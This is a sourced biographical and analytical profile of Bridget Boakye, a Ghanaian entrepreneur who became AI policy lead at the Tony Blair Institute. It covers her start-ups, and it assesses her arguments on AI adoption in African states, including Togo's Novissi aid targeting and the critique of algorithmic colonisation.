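# Bridget Boakye: from start-ups in Ghana to AI policy at the Tony Blair Institute

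## Education, teaching and start-up work before the Tony Blair Institute

Bridget Boakye is a Ghanaian entrepreneur, data scientist and writer who became the artificial intelligence (AI) policy lead at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), a not-for-profit organisation that advises governments. Before she advised African states on AI, the technology had featured in the sales pitch of her own start-up in Accra. Most of the evidence about her early working life comes from her blog and from biographical notes that she or her employers supplied, with a few news reports to check them against.

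### Education and teaching

Boakye lived in Ghana until the age of ten, when she joined her parents in the Bronx, New York, according to *Pulse Women’s Week* (2016), a profile in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard. She won a full scholarship to Swarthmore College, a small liberal arts college near Philadelphia, and graduated in 2012. *Bridget Boakye ’12*, a short biography from the college's Aydelotte Foundation, gives her degree as a BA in economics, while Swarthmore's *Aydelotte Foundation Announces Second Class of Frank 5 Fellows* lists her subjects as economics and education. Boakye said in *AI Policy Between the UK and Africa with Bridget Boakye*, an episode of the feminism and technology podcast The Good Robot, that much of her economics degree concerned African development and history.

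The college also took her back to Ghana in late 2011, for five months at the University of Ghana in Legon. It was her first stay in the country since she had emigrated, as Boakye recalled in *The Future Has An Ancient Heart*. She travelled through all ten of Ghana's regions and on to Togo and Benin. While an exchange student, she also worked for a research NGO but soon found that the role did not suit her, as Boakye (2019) wrote in *How to land a job before you move to Ghana*. Boakye explained in *Frank 5 Fellowship HOY* that her Swarthmore scholarship spared her fees and loans and left her free to work for African and diaspora communities, but that she left "deeply disillusioned" by the college's habit of questioning everything and unsure what she had to contribute.

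After graduating she taught mathematics in New York City, though the evidence for this is thin. The Aydelotte Foundation and re:publica's *Bridget Boakye*, a speaker's biography for a 2018 conference in Accra, both describe her as a "high performing NYC math teacher". The two texts are so alike that they count as one source, which Boakye probably wrote, and neither includes a school or date. The foundation also lists a pre-MBA leadership programme at the Yale School of Management, again without a year. In 2013 she spent two months in Nigeria, where she met young people from the American and British diaspora who had moved there for good to work and do business. She later gave that trip as one reason settling in Ghana came to seem natural to her.

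### Shypmate and other early jobs in Accra

In 2015 Boakye planned a long visit to Ghana to look at business opportunities. About a month before she left New York, she answered an Instagram advertisement and got a remote job as an editor for an online platform for young African women in business. She had no training in journalism, only a blog she had started after college. She does not name the platform in her account, but the description fits She Leads Africa, for which she wrote career articles in 2016. The Aydelotte Foundation calls her a "founding employee" of She Leads Africa. If this was the same job, "early employee" would be a safer description, because she got the job through a public advertisement.

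She moved to Accra in January 2016, aged 25, and became Ghana manager of Shypmate, a delivery company co-founded by a cousin. Vanguard reported that the cousin offered her the job, but Boakye remembers proposing herself for it.

Shypmate paid people already flying from the United States to Ghana or Nigeria to carry goods that customers there had ordered online. Its four founders, three Nigerians and a Ghanaian, ran it from San Mateo, California. The technology news site Techpoint Africa described the procedure on launch day in *These young Africans are about to disrupt the way you ship* (2016). A customer pasted a product link into Shypmate's website, entered the details, chose an airport for collection and paid for the item and delivery together through PayPal. Shypmate then found a traveller, bought the item and sent it to that person. The customer and traveller met at the airport or another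 convenient place, and Shypmate paid the traveller once the customer had checked the goods. To discourage theft, the company recorded each traveller's identity papers, passport and itinerary, and collected US Social Security numbers.

Shypmate's main appeal was its low price. Perry Ogwuche, one of the founders, said that sending a $50 pair of shoes to Ghana by DHL had cost $250 and taken about a week. Shypmate charged $25, he said, and promised delivery in five to ten days but averaged three to five. These figures, from Y Combinator's *Shypmate (W16) Brings the Sharing Economy to International Shipping* (2016), call for some caution because Shypmate made the comparison itself and Y Combinator, a Californian start-up accelerator, had invested $120,000 in the company. According to Vanguard, travellers received 70 percent of the delivery fee, which would have left Shypmate $7.50 from a $25 parcel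 for staff, marketing and other costs.

Boakye promoted the service, talked to customers, met other entrepreneurs, and worked with her team to find travellers for the orders. She did not found the company or build its software. She told Vanguard that the weekly events for start-ups in Accra had surprised her, because people had warned her to expect a struggle. The obstacle she described was everyday sexism. When she was handing out fliers at an event, a young man told her that he wanted her and not the flier.

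Shypmate completed over 100 deliveries in two months of testing before its launch in January 2016, and changed its name to Envyl in April 2017. Some months later it went quiet, then resumed for Ghana only, accepting only Amazon orders and limiting how much each customer could order per week. It then stalled, according to Techpoint Africa's *Where is YC-backed Envyl delivering packages to now?*. Chisom Ebinama, another founder, blamed a lack of capital. The team had sold possessions and run up credit card debt to keep going, and half of them took other jobs. Boakye had probably left, or at least divided her time, well before it stalled. Her *FEATURED ARTICLES* lists, under 2016, an interview with a co-founder of YNG Interns Africa, the internship platform that Boakye started after Shypmate.

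Her other jobs from this period are less well documented. The Aydelotte Foundation and re:publica both name her as a founding employee of Babu Global in Ghana, but they give no dates and don't say what the firm did or what her job was. Boakye also lists work or consulting for Africa Schools Online, the Africa Blockchain Institute, Springfield and Net2TV. In *Top 5 tips for successfully pitching your African business* (Boakye, 2020), she says she spent her first three years in Ghana changing jobs often, volunteering and living largely on savings. She treated those years as a way to learn the market, which explains why so many companies appear only briefly in her biographies.

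She also founded ChaleKasa. The 2018 conference biography describes it as a customer review website, while other descriptions call it an events company that brought together Ghanaians and members of the diaspora. Both are right, since Boakye called it an "events/review company" in December 2019, when she was still running it.

### TalentsinAfrica

Boakye co-founded TalentsinAfrica, a recruitment and skills platform in Accra and the venture that later biographies mention most. It existed by 2018, when re:publica listed her as a founding partner. According to the team list on VC4A's *TalentsinAfrica Talents Searching Platform*, her colleagues included a software engineer, Isaac Bremang Darko, as well as Emmanuel Leslie Addae and Daniel Amoako Antwi, who had together founded Africa Skills Hub, a workplace training organisation. VC4A is a website where African start-ups publish their own profiles.

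Job seekers took the company's own tests, worked on skills they lacked and earned badges for those they could demonstrate. The platform then matched them to vacancies, the company explained on VC4A. Employers got recruitment software and a database of detailed candidate profiles with test scores, so they could shortlist candidates by score, according to a different version of the company's profile, VC4A's *TalentsinAfrica*. The platform was based on the idea that employers should hire for ability and potential instead of credentials. Boakye linked this to her own schooling. She said in May 2019 that a charter school in the South Bronx had given her opportunities as a young immigrant, and that she wanted the platform to do the same for young Africans without influential contacts. She aimed to match one million of them to jobs by 2024.

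Descriptions of the company's platform differ on how much artificial intelligence (AI) it used. *Ghanaian business emerges top 3 start-ups at Oxford University Africa Innovation Fair* (Addae, 2019) makes the strongest claim, describing a platform "backed with AI Skills Assessment algorithm". The article ran as business news on the site GhanaWeb, but Addae was on the company's team, so this is the company's claim about itself. According to the company's more modest profile on VC4A, the tests produce scores and the platform collects data "to feed to our artificial intelligence software". The profile doesn't explain what that software predicted or how well it did so.

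Boakye was franker than either. Her team wanted to build AI into its product, but she wrote in *This is what I learned from pitching my African startup*, a post from early 2019, that the application was "perhaps a decade in the making". She kept AI in the pitch because it already affected the company's costs and choice of infrastructure, and because foreign judges wanted a business that looked ready for the future. She added that the judges at Harvard asked every founder who mentioned AI or machine learning why they had done so, to find out whether the term was more than a buzzword. Together, these accounts suggest that the company had a set of scored skills tests and planned to train software on the results later. VC4A lists Darko's skills as web and mobile development, which is consistent with that reading but doesn't prove it. There is no record of an independent test of the assessment,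 or of the number of candidates, employers or placements.

The same caution applies to the phrase "one of Africa's fastest-growing" platforms. It appears in a 2019 news item on MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, and again years later in the biography accompanying Boakye's interview on The Good Robot. Neither gives a growth figure to support it. The news item is also warmly worded on behalf of "the team and investors at TalentsinAfrica", so it probably began as a press release.

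The prizes are better documented, though smaller than the biographies suggest. In February 2019 Boakye pitched at two American student-run conferences on African business. She came second at Georgetown University. At Harvard she won no prize but was invited to join the Harambe Entrepreneur Alliance, which Stanford Social Innovation Review describes as a network of 304 entrepreneurs from 34 African countries. She thought the Harvard winners had told better stories because they spoke of losing a parent or a patient, while her own story "was good but not personal".

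She joined the alliance in April 2019. MyJoyOnline reported that the new members signed its declaration on April 7 in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire. The biography on The Good Robot gives October 2019, but Addae was already listing the Harambe selection among the company's honours on May 27. TalentsinAfrica was one of 20 companies in that year's class. The $400 million in investment that MyJoyOnline also mentions went to better-known ventures in the network, such as Andela and Flutterwave.

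Accounts of how Boakye placed at the Oxford Africa Conference's Innovation Fair, where she pitched on May 17, 2019, are also unclear. The headline of Addae's report put the company in the "top 3", and the biography on The Good Robot repeats this, but Boakye told Addae only that they were "among the top finalists". Three finalists pitched, and Addae reported no ranking among them, so "top three" means that she was one of the three finalists. Arunma Oteh, a former head of Nigeria's Securities and Exchange Commission, pledged $1,000 to each finalist.

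It is unclear what became of TalentsinAfrica. Boakye still described it as an active company around the start of June 2019. That December, she published an account of her career that left it out and said she was managing two other companies, ChaleKasa and Africans on China. Her involvement seems to have ended, or at least lessened, in the second half of 2019. There is no record of an announcement of a closure, a sale or her departure, or of how far the company got towards its goal of a million jobs.

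### Writing, organising and the Swarthmore fellowship

Writing was Boakye's most consistent work in these years. She kept a blog in 2012 and 2013 and contributed to the American site Blavity in 2015. She wrote most for Face2Face Africa, a news site for the African diaspora, which published more than 400 of her articles in 2018 and 2019. The most popular were on history. Judging by her own count of shares, they reached a far larger audience than any of her companies is known to have had. She counted some 850,000 shares for a piece about Igbo captives who killed themselves off the US coast in 1803, and 173,000 for another on cornrow hairstyles as escape maps under slavery.

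Boakye founded Africans on China with Seth Avusuglo, an economics graduate of the University of Ghana who worked in telecoms, to give Africans more of a voice on relations with China. It also helped businesses buy from Chinese suppliers or sell in China. The group held monthly events and hosted its first online discussion, on Twitter, on January 30, 2019. People soon began to ask Boakye for advice about China. In her post *These 4 young Africans are the leading voice on China-Africa relations*, she wrote that her knowledge was "very limited" and referred them to four people who had lived there. She also co-founded Women's Corner GH, a collective of women in Ghana who write and produce media, and belonged to the Accra hub of the Global Shapers, the World Economic Forum's network of young people.

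In June 2018, Swarthmore's Aydelotte Foundation named Boakye one of five Frank 5 Fellows for 2018–19. The fellows are alumni under 30 who publicly share their career stories to show what a liberal arts education leads to. It was a publicity and outreach role that involved no research. Boakye wrote that the news came when she was probably doubting her decision to move. For her fellowship event, she hosted a dinner in Accra on March 6, 2019, Ghana's independence day. About 30 guests discussed what local Ghanaians and returning members of the diaspora could build together, including whether newcomers should adapt to lateness or insist that it change.

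### The move into data science

Boakye came to data science late and for business reasons. In late 2018 she saw that the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, a network of postgraduate centres, was starting a master's programme in machine learning in Rwanda. She asked several times about applying, but was told that she needed a first degree in mathematics, statistics, computing or a related science, and that economics did not qualify.

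She enrolled instead in the Flatiron School's intensive course of nearly four months, which covered programming, probability, linear algebra and machine learning. She began in late May 2019, within about two weeks of the Oxford pitch. Boakye explained her choice in *Towards Data Science*, weighing the course against an MBA. She argued that her company would soon have to hire data scientists, and she preferred to be a founder who could do the work herself. She also hoped to persuade people who studied African politics, history and economics to become "radically technical" about their contributions. The course had no African content, so she planned to add it herself.

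Boakye had no formal training in AI when she presented TalentsinAfrica at Georgetown, Harvard and Oxford as a company with plans for AI. On The Good Robot, she likewise described starting with business development in her start-up years and coming to the technical side later.

By December 2019 Boakye was working in data science. On her website she called herself a data scientist and consultant who used data to improve business and social outcomes, but she did not name her clients. In February 2020 she took second place at the Ghana National Pitch Competition, and she was advising a group of Ghanaian companies on how to raise money. She had also published a book of poems, *Should I Return*. The clearest public example of her new skills was her analysis that year of Twitter data on what she called the worst week in China-Africa relations, done for the China Africa Project, a news and analysis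 site.

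## Her posts at the Tony Blair Institute

Boakye joined TBI's staff around the time she moved into data science, and by late 2022 she was leading its AI policy work from Accra. The dates and titles come mostly from her own remarks and from introductions to her public appearances.

### What the institute does

Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, founded TBI, which is based in London. The institute advises political leaders on strategy, policy and delivery, in fields from digital transformation to health and security, according to the World Economic Forum's short profile, *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*. By September 2025 it had more than 900 staff and was working in at least 45 countries, as reported in the New Statesman's *Who does the Tony Blair Institute really work for?* (2025).

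Unlike many think tanks, TBI has advisers who work directly with governments as well as publishing research. An undated job advert, the Tony Blair Institute's *Policy Lead*, describes the organisation's two divisions at the time. The Government Advisory teams helped leaders carry out reforms in Africa, the Middle East, Eastern Europe and South Asia. They had "both non-profit partners and a client base", which suggests that some governments paid for the help. The second division, Policy Futures, developed policy on technology, extremism and the centre ground of British politics.

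The advisers' experience also informed the published papers. The Tony Blair Institute's *A Just Transition for Africa* (2021), for example, recommended ways for policymakers in high-income countries to work better with African governments on development and climate change. It drew on TBI's support to 17 African countries, where its advisers worked at the centre of government and with sectors such as energy and agriculture. TBI's 2022 report on AI adoption in Africa came with a toolkit of questions and activities for policymakers, which advisers could use in their work with ministries.

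Technology seems to have become more central to TBI. The job advert listed it as one of three policy subjects. By November 2024, when TBI supplied a profile for a trade conference in Cape Town, it was promising to use technology across strategy, policy and delivery, according to Africa Tech Festival's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*.

### The Internet Policy Unit

Boakye worked in the Internet Policy Unit, part of TBI's Technology and Public Policy programme. Chris Yiu, a former general manager at Uber who had also worked at the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, led the programme at one stage, according to the Open Rights Group's undated biography, *Chris Yiu*.

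The job advert gives the best description of the unit. TBI was looking for four policy leads, to work in London, San Francisco, Accra or Singapore: two generalists, an economist, and a specialist in data and research. Each would plan research, write papers and briefings, build contacts in government and the technology industry, and speak in public. Some would also manage analysts. The unit wanted rules for the internet that worked "with the reality of the Internet rather than trying to fight it". The advert listed online harms, platform regulation and competition in digital markets among the unit's subjects. It does not mention AI, so Boakye's specialism was either added later or only a small part of the unit's work when TBI was recruiting.

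This advert shows that the unit was willing to hire in Accra and wanted people who could work with data, though there is no evidence that Boakye applied through it. She had an economics degree and, from 2019, training in data science, but almost none of her earlier work had been in public policy.

TBI had another team for technology and development, with a particular focus on Africa. *Belinda Baah*, a speaker's biography from Africa Tech Summit, calls it the Tech for Development Unit. The Ghanaian news site Citi Newsroom identified Sinit Zeru as director of the Technology & Development Policy Unit, which is probably the same team. Boakye's title as AI lead therefore does not imply that she ran all of TBI's technology policy for Africa.

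### When she joined and what her title was

Boakye mentioned in passing that she "started this role in early 2020" when she joined a panel by video at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a United Nations meeting held in Addis Ababa in late 2022. The quotation comes from the session transcript, IGF's *Afro-feminist AI Governance* (2022). The organisers made it from live captions and warn that it may contain errors. For example, the moderator appears to thank a "Kojo Boakye" who was not on the panel.

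The date is still plausible. Boakye's 2018 biography for re:publica lists her start-ups but no post at TBI, and in December 2019 she still described herself as a data scientist and consultant. It is less clear what she meant by "this role." She may have been AI lead from the beginning, or she may have joined TBI in early 2020 in a more junior post and counted from then. No source gives an exact starting date or an earlier title.

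On the same panel she introduced herself as "the artificial intelligence lead" at TBI. In her interview on The Good Robot she called herself its "artificial intelligence policy leader", while the biography published with the interview listed her as AI lead in the Internet Policy Unit. All three titles most likely describe the same job.

The last dated source for any of these posts is AIhub's *Bridget Boakye on AI policy between the UK and Africa* (2023), which republished the podcast's introduction and biography on April 3, 2023. The conversation was probably recorded several months earlier, in the autumn of 2022. Boakye talked about a summit of September 14, 2022 as a past event, but said that TBI's report on AI in Africa was still to come. By the IGF meeting she was inviting people to read a recently published TBI report, apparently the same one. The podcast's web page has an "updated"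 date of February 10, 2025, but this only shows that someone edited the page, not that she still held the job.

Her post after April 2023 is unconfirmed, as is any title that would make her responsible for technology policy across all of Africa. The Tony Blair Institute has continued to publish on her subject without naming her prominently. Its long paper on AI in African governments, *Governing in the Age of AI* (2025), lists Rishon Chimboza and Nzioka Waita at the top as contributors. They recommended that each country set up a national AI council and a national data office, place AI teams in its main ministries, and share computing power with its neighbours. Boakye's absence from the list does not prove that she had left the institute, since she could have moved to other work.

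TBI may also have reorganised its teams. The Tony Blair Institute's undated staff page *Elizabeth Seger* places a senior policy adviser in "AI Policy & Governance" and does not mention an Internet Policy Unit. "AI Policy & Governance" could be a new name for the old unit or a different team.

### What the job involved

Boakye told The Good Robot that she led "the core group" at TBI that analysed and designed practical advice for governments on using AI to deliver for their citizens. She lived in Accra at the time. She did not say how many people were in the group or whether she managed them.

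Boakye's group began its advice with what a government wanted to achieve, then considered what the technology could do at the time and whether the country had the digital infrastructure to run it. At the IGF meeting, she said TBI also helped officials understand AI and then test it, and she wanted researchers, civil society and industry to join in providing training and workshops. She said TBI also supplied tools, such as the toolkit in the 2022 report, which officials could use when considering ethics, digital inclusion or procurement. She also spoke about conversations with women ministers responsible for technology.

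This puts her on the policy side of TBI, close to the advisory teams but not necessarily part of them. There is no evidence that she was posted to a ministry, and no source names a government that changed a policy on her advice. Advisory work is often confidential, so the lack of examples is weak evidence of how useful her work was.

Other organisations also worked in this field. Yolanda Lannquist, another member of the IGF panel, worked for The Future Society, a non-profit concerned with AI governance. She said it had led the development of national AI strategies with Rwanda, Ghana and Tunisia, in a project with GIZ, the German development agency. By her account, The Future Society rather than TBI was the lead adviser on the national strategy in Boakye's own country. Lannquist praised TBI's leadership in training policymakers, though this was a fellow panellist's compliment rather than an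 assessment of the training.

### The African Women in AI initiative

In Accra on September 14, 2022, TBI hosted the first African Women in Artificial Intelligence Summit, the best-documented event connected with Boakye's time at the institute. She said on The Good Robot that the summit grew out of TBI's African Women in AI initiative, and that TBI also had a broader programme for women in technology policy.

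All the speakers were African women. TBI invited government officials, investors and technology enthusiasts to hear them, hoping to connect people working in AI with those who make decisions about it. Participants called for investment and training to bring more African women into the field, so that new products would be inclusive and accessible. TBI also launched a social media campaign, #AI1000, and asked Africans working in AI to publicise their efforts to advance it, such as training sessions and online discussions.

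Press reports identify only a few of the speakers. Veronica Sackey, a director at Ghana's Ministry of Communications and Digitalization, read a speech for the minister, Ursula Owusu-Ekuful. The minister said in it that adopting AI "is not a goal in itself" and that countries first need internet access, digital literacy and suitable regulation. She also listed her ministry's plans, which included AI education, preparing young people for jobs in AI, and investment in applied research. Zeru spoke for TBI and presented AI as a new area in which people had to fight for justice, equality and representation. Boakye later recalled someone from Access Now, a digital rights organisation, talking about governments that shut down the internet. Shutdowns leave whole populations out of the data developers use to build AI systems.

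Zeru had made a similar case at another summit, on women in AI ethics, arguing that Africans would join the technological revolution as equals only if their own efforts were inclusive. She had come to Britain as a child refugee and later spent more than a decade living and working across Africa, mostly with governments through TBI.

All three reports of the summit most likely came from one press release. *Maiden edition of African Women AI Summit held in Accra* (Dadzie, 2022) opens with the same sentences as Citi Newsroom's report, and Graphic Online's *Women urged to take active roles in Artificial Intelligence* has the same quotation, attributed to unnamed "stakeholders". The reports are good evidence for the summit's date, host and purpose, but weaker evidence for what it achieved. None of them gives an attendance figure or describes any training or funding that followed.

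Boakye's part in the summit is uncertain. Citi Newsroom named Zeru's unit as the organiser and did not mention her. She was probably involved in some way, because she described the initiative as "ours" when she spoke for TBI and knew what the speakers had said, but the sources do not support calling her its founder or organiser.

### The dispute over TBI's funding

In September 2025 the New Statesman published an investigation by Peter Geoghegan and May Bulman into TBI's largest known source of money, the personal foundation of Larry Ellison, founder of the software company Oracle. The foundation had given or pledged TBI at least £257 million since 2021. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale interviewed 29 current and former TBI employees, most of them anonymously, according to Agência Pública, a Brazilian outlet that also published the findings. Some alleged that enthusiasm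 for AI had crowded out nuance at TBI and that its work came close to lobbying for Oracle. Democracy for Sale's *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair* raised the concern that Oracle has a commercial interest in who gets access to Britain's most valuable data, a question on which Blair has influence. The reporters did not claim that Blair's belief in AI was insincere. The size of the donations is better established than their effect on TBI's advice, for which the main evidence is the testimony of unnamed staff. The allegations about the institute are not evidence about Boakye's own conduct, although the donations began while she was working there.

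## What she has argued about AI in African states

Boakye made her fullest public case about AI on the podcast The Good Robot, in a conversation with co-host Kerry Mackereth shortly before TBI published its 2022 report on AI adoption in Africa. She argued that African governments should adopt AI where it helps them serve their citizens, and should judge each system by how well it suits local conditions. She considered dependence on foreign technology a serious risk, but not a reason to hold back from adopting AI.

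### Good technology and responsible innovation

Boakye defined good technology as technology that lets people live and act within their own social and cultural contexts. She credited much of her thinking to Chakanetsa Mavhunga, an MIT professor who studies African history and technology. Mavhunga argues that the usual picture of technology, as something made in laboratories and factories, leaves out much of what people in Africa and the rest of the Global South have built. Boakye therefore also looks for technology in villages and forests, and does not limit the word to digital tools.

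Her example was the true story behind the film *The Boy Who Harnessed the Wind*, in which a Malawian boy builds a windmill from scrap to pump water to his family's cornfields during a drought. She saw people in Accra doing the same, turning waste into things they can use. To get more good technology, she said, people need the knowledge, resources and funding to build what is useful to them. She linked this to feminism, which she understood to mean that everyone should have the chance to live within the context of their own identity.

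The definition covers almost anything useful, so a minister could not use it to choose between a hospital scheduling system and a crop-disease app. It helps more with ruling things out. Later in the interview, Boakye said TBI would not want to persuade governments to adopt emotion-recognition software, because it might have little to do with what their citizens needed.

Boakye valued AI ethics as an academic field but avoided the term with policymakers, because it meant little to them. She preferred "responsible innovation", which covers technology in general and lets people bring their own understanding to it. She also thought that many young Africans saw AI ethics as a Western field to which they had nothing to contribute. Yet she counted Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, two of the field's best-known researchers, among the African women doing this work.

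To make the idea familiar, she tells African audiences about Wangari Maathai, who founded the Green Belt Movement in Kenya in the 1970s and in 2004 became the first African woman to win the Nobel Peace Prize. Boakye presents Maathai, whom people remember mainly as an activist, as an innovator who won local support by combining environmental restoration with community development and training. Boakye's other example is a woman in 1920s Botswana, whose name is missing from the transcript, who used a tribal levy to build a public health system decades before Britain had the National Health Service.

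Both stories are about winning consent and finding money, which any government AI project also has to do. They are less useful for problems specific to software, such as a system whose errors mostly affect one group. Boakye prefers the term "responsible innovation" to "AI ethics", which she said leaves a lot undefined, but "responsible innovation" is even more open to interpretation. It is a sensible way to start a conversation with officials, but a weak standard to hold them to, because a ministry could endorse it without giving up any particular use of AI.

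### Cautious optimism

Boakye described AI as probably one of the biggest economic opportunities open to countries and their leaders. She put this first because many countries still need growth to improve their citizens' lives, a point she thought the gloomier critics of AI could miss. She also cautioned that the scale and complexity of Africa's problems make it easy to believe that AI will fix them all. She expected the benefits to spread evenly only if governments worked to make that happen.

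She saw the most promise for AI in health care, agriculture and public services. She said it could widen access to health care for millions of people and that agriculture could gain from data and analytics, but she gave an example only for public services, from Togo. Later articles in African Business gave examples for the other two. One by TBI, published in September 2023, cited Zipline, whose drones deliver medical supplies in Ghana and Rwanda. *Why Africa's leaders need to prioritise AI*, from May 2024, cited crop monitoring in Kenya and Mozambique.

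Boakye also mentioned three areas where work had already begun. Google had helped Mali digitise the Timbuktu manuscripts and put them online, and conservationists were using cloud databases to record wildlife. As she described them, these examples mostly involve storing and sharing records, so they are better evidence for digitisation than for AI. Her third example, language technology, does depend on AI. Africans speak more than 2,000 languages, and she expected automatic translation to let more people use the internet and public services.

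### The $1.5 trillion forecast

The largest figure in Boakye's argument was a $1.5 trillion market by 2030, which she attributed to the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA). She said this depended on Africa capturing 10 percent of the AI market, which would take work.

The figure probably comes from a forecast for the whole world. *Empowering Africa* (2024), a survey of AI adoption and policy on the continent, cites a 2017 prediction by the consulting firm PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. A tenth of that is $1.57 trillion. If UNECA reached its number this way, the forecast depends entirely on an assumed 10 percent share, rather than on adding up estimates of what AI could do for African farms, clinics or banks.

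It is generous to assume that Africa would gain $1.5 trillion, or about a tenth, of the $15.7 trillion that AI is forecast to add to the world economy. Microsoft's *Governing AI in Africa* (2024) equates $1.5 trillion with half of the continent's current economy, which puts African output at about $3 trillion, or roughly 3 percent of the world's. Africa's share of the gains would therefore have to be about three times its present share of the world economy. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) later repeated the $15.7 trillion forecast but noted that developing countries were not expected to see much of this growth.

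PwC and Boakye also described the money differently. PwC forecast a rise in economic output, which would include the extra maize a farmer grows with better advice. Boakye spoke of a "market", which suggests sales of AI products. TBI's 2023 article in African Business called it a "$1.5 trillion AI economy" and dropped the 10 percent condition, as did Microsoft when it gave the sum. Boakye's version was more careful than these, but the figure still depends on Africa doing far better than its present position suggests.

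### Cash aid in Togo

Boakye's best evidence was Togo's emergency aid during the COVID-19 pandemic. She said the first round of aid missed some places, so the government worked with researchers to analyse satellite images, found where need was greatest and sent help there. This is broadly right, but she left out the mobile phone records the programme used to choose individual recipients.

*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the programme, called Novissi, worked. The government launched it in April 2020 and paid recipients about $10 every two weeks through their phones. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth, so it used the voter roll. At first it paid people in and around the capital, Lomé, who had registered as informal workers. This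 helped people who had lost work in the lockdown, but they were not necessarily the poorest in the country.

To extend the programme to the countryside, the researchers worked in two steps:

- They took existing public estimates of wealth for every square of 2.4 by 2.4 kilometres, which came from applying machine learning to satellite images. Averaging these by population gave a figure for each canton, Togo's smallest administrative unit, and the programme focused on the 100 poorest.
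- They surveyed a sample of phone subscribers about their living standards and matched the answers to records of how each person used the phone. An algorithm learned which patterns went with poverty and then scored the other subscribers, so that the poorest came first.

The budget covered 29 percent of people in the eligible areas, so Aiken and colleagues asked what share of the poorest 29 percent each method would wrongly leave out. They tested the rural programme on a phone survey of 8,915 people and simulated a national one using an earlier household survey of 4,171.

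| Method of choosing recipients | Poorest missed, rural programme | Poorest missed, simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupational group | 59% | 48% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
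| Original rule (informal workers) | 78% | 76% |
| Household means test (needs a full register) | no data | 37% |

The algorithm found only 47 percent of the poorest people in the rural areas, but it did better than any alternative the government could have used there. A lottery would have found about 30 percent, and the original rule would have done even worse. In the national simulation, however, simply paying farm workers, the poorest occupational group, was slightly more accurate than the phone method.

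These rates probably make the system look better than it was. The rural survey covered only phone subscribers, and people without access to a phone could not receive the money at all. The researchers also measured poverty in that survey with a formula that captures only about 48 percent of the variation in what people consume. They had built the system they were evaluating, though they openly reported its weaknesses, including how quickly it lost precision. When the model or phone data was about 18 months out of date, precision fell by 10 to 14 percent, nearly as much as the method had gained over choosing recipients by area.

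Novissi supports both Boakye's optimism and her caution. AI helped because Togo needed to act quickly and lacked better records. In the simulation, a household means test would have missed fewer poor people, although Aiken and colleagues warn that such tests also lose accuracy over time. A government with a few years to prepare might do better to invest in a good register.

### Internet access and data protection

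Novissi's dependence on phones is part of a wider problem that Boakye described. People who are offline leave little data, so developers train AI systems on datasets that do not represent the people those systems will affect. She pointed to gaps in internet access between men and women and between town and countryside, and to governments that shut down the internet. Brookings' *Why Africa should sequence, not rush into AI* puts internet penetration in Africa at 38 percent, against 68 percent worldwide, and describes a hospital in Gabon where nurses still keep the patient register by hand and sometimes misplace whole histories.

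Brookings, an American think tank, cites such gaps as a reason to adopt AI in stages. Boakye also wanted governments to check that their infrastructure could support a system before adopting it, so the two differ mainly on pace. For Gabon, her test would probably favour electronic records before AI.

She also wanted more countries to pass data protection laws, which about half of African countries had in 2020. She argued that without them, people lose trust in digital services and the whole sector suffers. This applies to her own example, Novissi, which relied on the records of Togo's two phone operators. Such laws can also give governments some power over foreign companies. In July 2024, Nigeria's competition and consumer regulator fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, $220 million for breaking local data protection rules, according to the Tony Blair Institute.

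### Algorithmic colonisation

The obstacle that most directly challenges Boakye's case for adoption is algorithmic colonisation, an idea she credited to Abeba Birhane. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), Birhane argues that Western technology companies now exercise a kind of control over African societies that colonial states once sought by force, and that they do so by owning the digital infrastructure and presenting their products as solutions to social problems.

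Birhane sees two kinds of harm in imported systems. First, they may not suit local conditions. Mammograms, for example, do little to reduce deaths from breast cancer in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. Physical examination serves them better. Health software designed in the West could be similarly unsuited to African patients. Second, imports crowd out local products. Birhane quotes an estimate that Nigeria imports 90 percent of the software it uses, which leaves local developers to make add-ons.

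Boakye accepted this diagnosis and said it was more than a theory, citing an MIT report on facial recognition tools developed abroad and tested in South Africa. Adams (2022), in *AI in Africa*, also found that foreign AI dominated the region and might not suit local priorities. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* (2023) also reports that foreign companies, with data centres overseas, run most of sub-Saharan Africa's cloud computing.

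She still concluded that governments should adopt AI, but should refuse products that are harmful or don't work as promised, and leave room for local ones. Her position is closer to Birhane's than the word "colonisation" might suggest. Birhane criticises the business model of the largest companies but does not reject AI, or even AI made in the West, and praises a Kenyan researcher's model for detecting disease in cassava plants.

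Boakye and Birhane differ over how far a government can protect itself by buying carefully. Boakye's remedy depends on officials who can recognise a bad product and have something better to buy. If Birhane is right that imports stunt local industry, there will be fewer local alternatives each year, and careful purchasing will not be enough. Boakye did not say how governments should keep those alternatives available, for example through procurement rules or public funding for local firms. She also praised Google's work in Mali, while Birhane names Google among the companies that control much of Africa's digital infrastructure.

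Novissi does not settle the disagreement. A government and university researchers ran it for public ends, so it was not the corporate model that Birhane attacks. But its method resembles lenders' use of phone activity to decide who deserves credit, which worries Birhane. A poor household in Togo could not easily have known why an algorithm had passed it over. The strongest point in Boakye's favour is that waiting for a locally built alternative would have left many poor people without money during the pandemic.

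### The 2022 report and TBI's later work

The podcast's reading list names TBI's 2022 report, *Reaping the Rewards of the Next Technological Revolution*. Boakye's share in writing it is unclear.

TBI's later descriptions of the report match what she said in the interview. In September 2023, TBI said it had already set out steps for African countries to adopt AI strategically at the national level, apparently referring to this report. TBI also cites it for the argument that regulation can encourage innovation, because stable and predictable rules attract investment, stimulate competition and build public trust. This is a broader version of Boakye's case for data protection laws. The accompanying toolkit was meant to help governments find possible uses for AI and potential partners.

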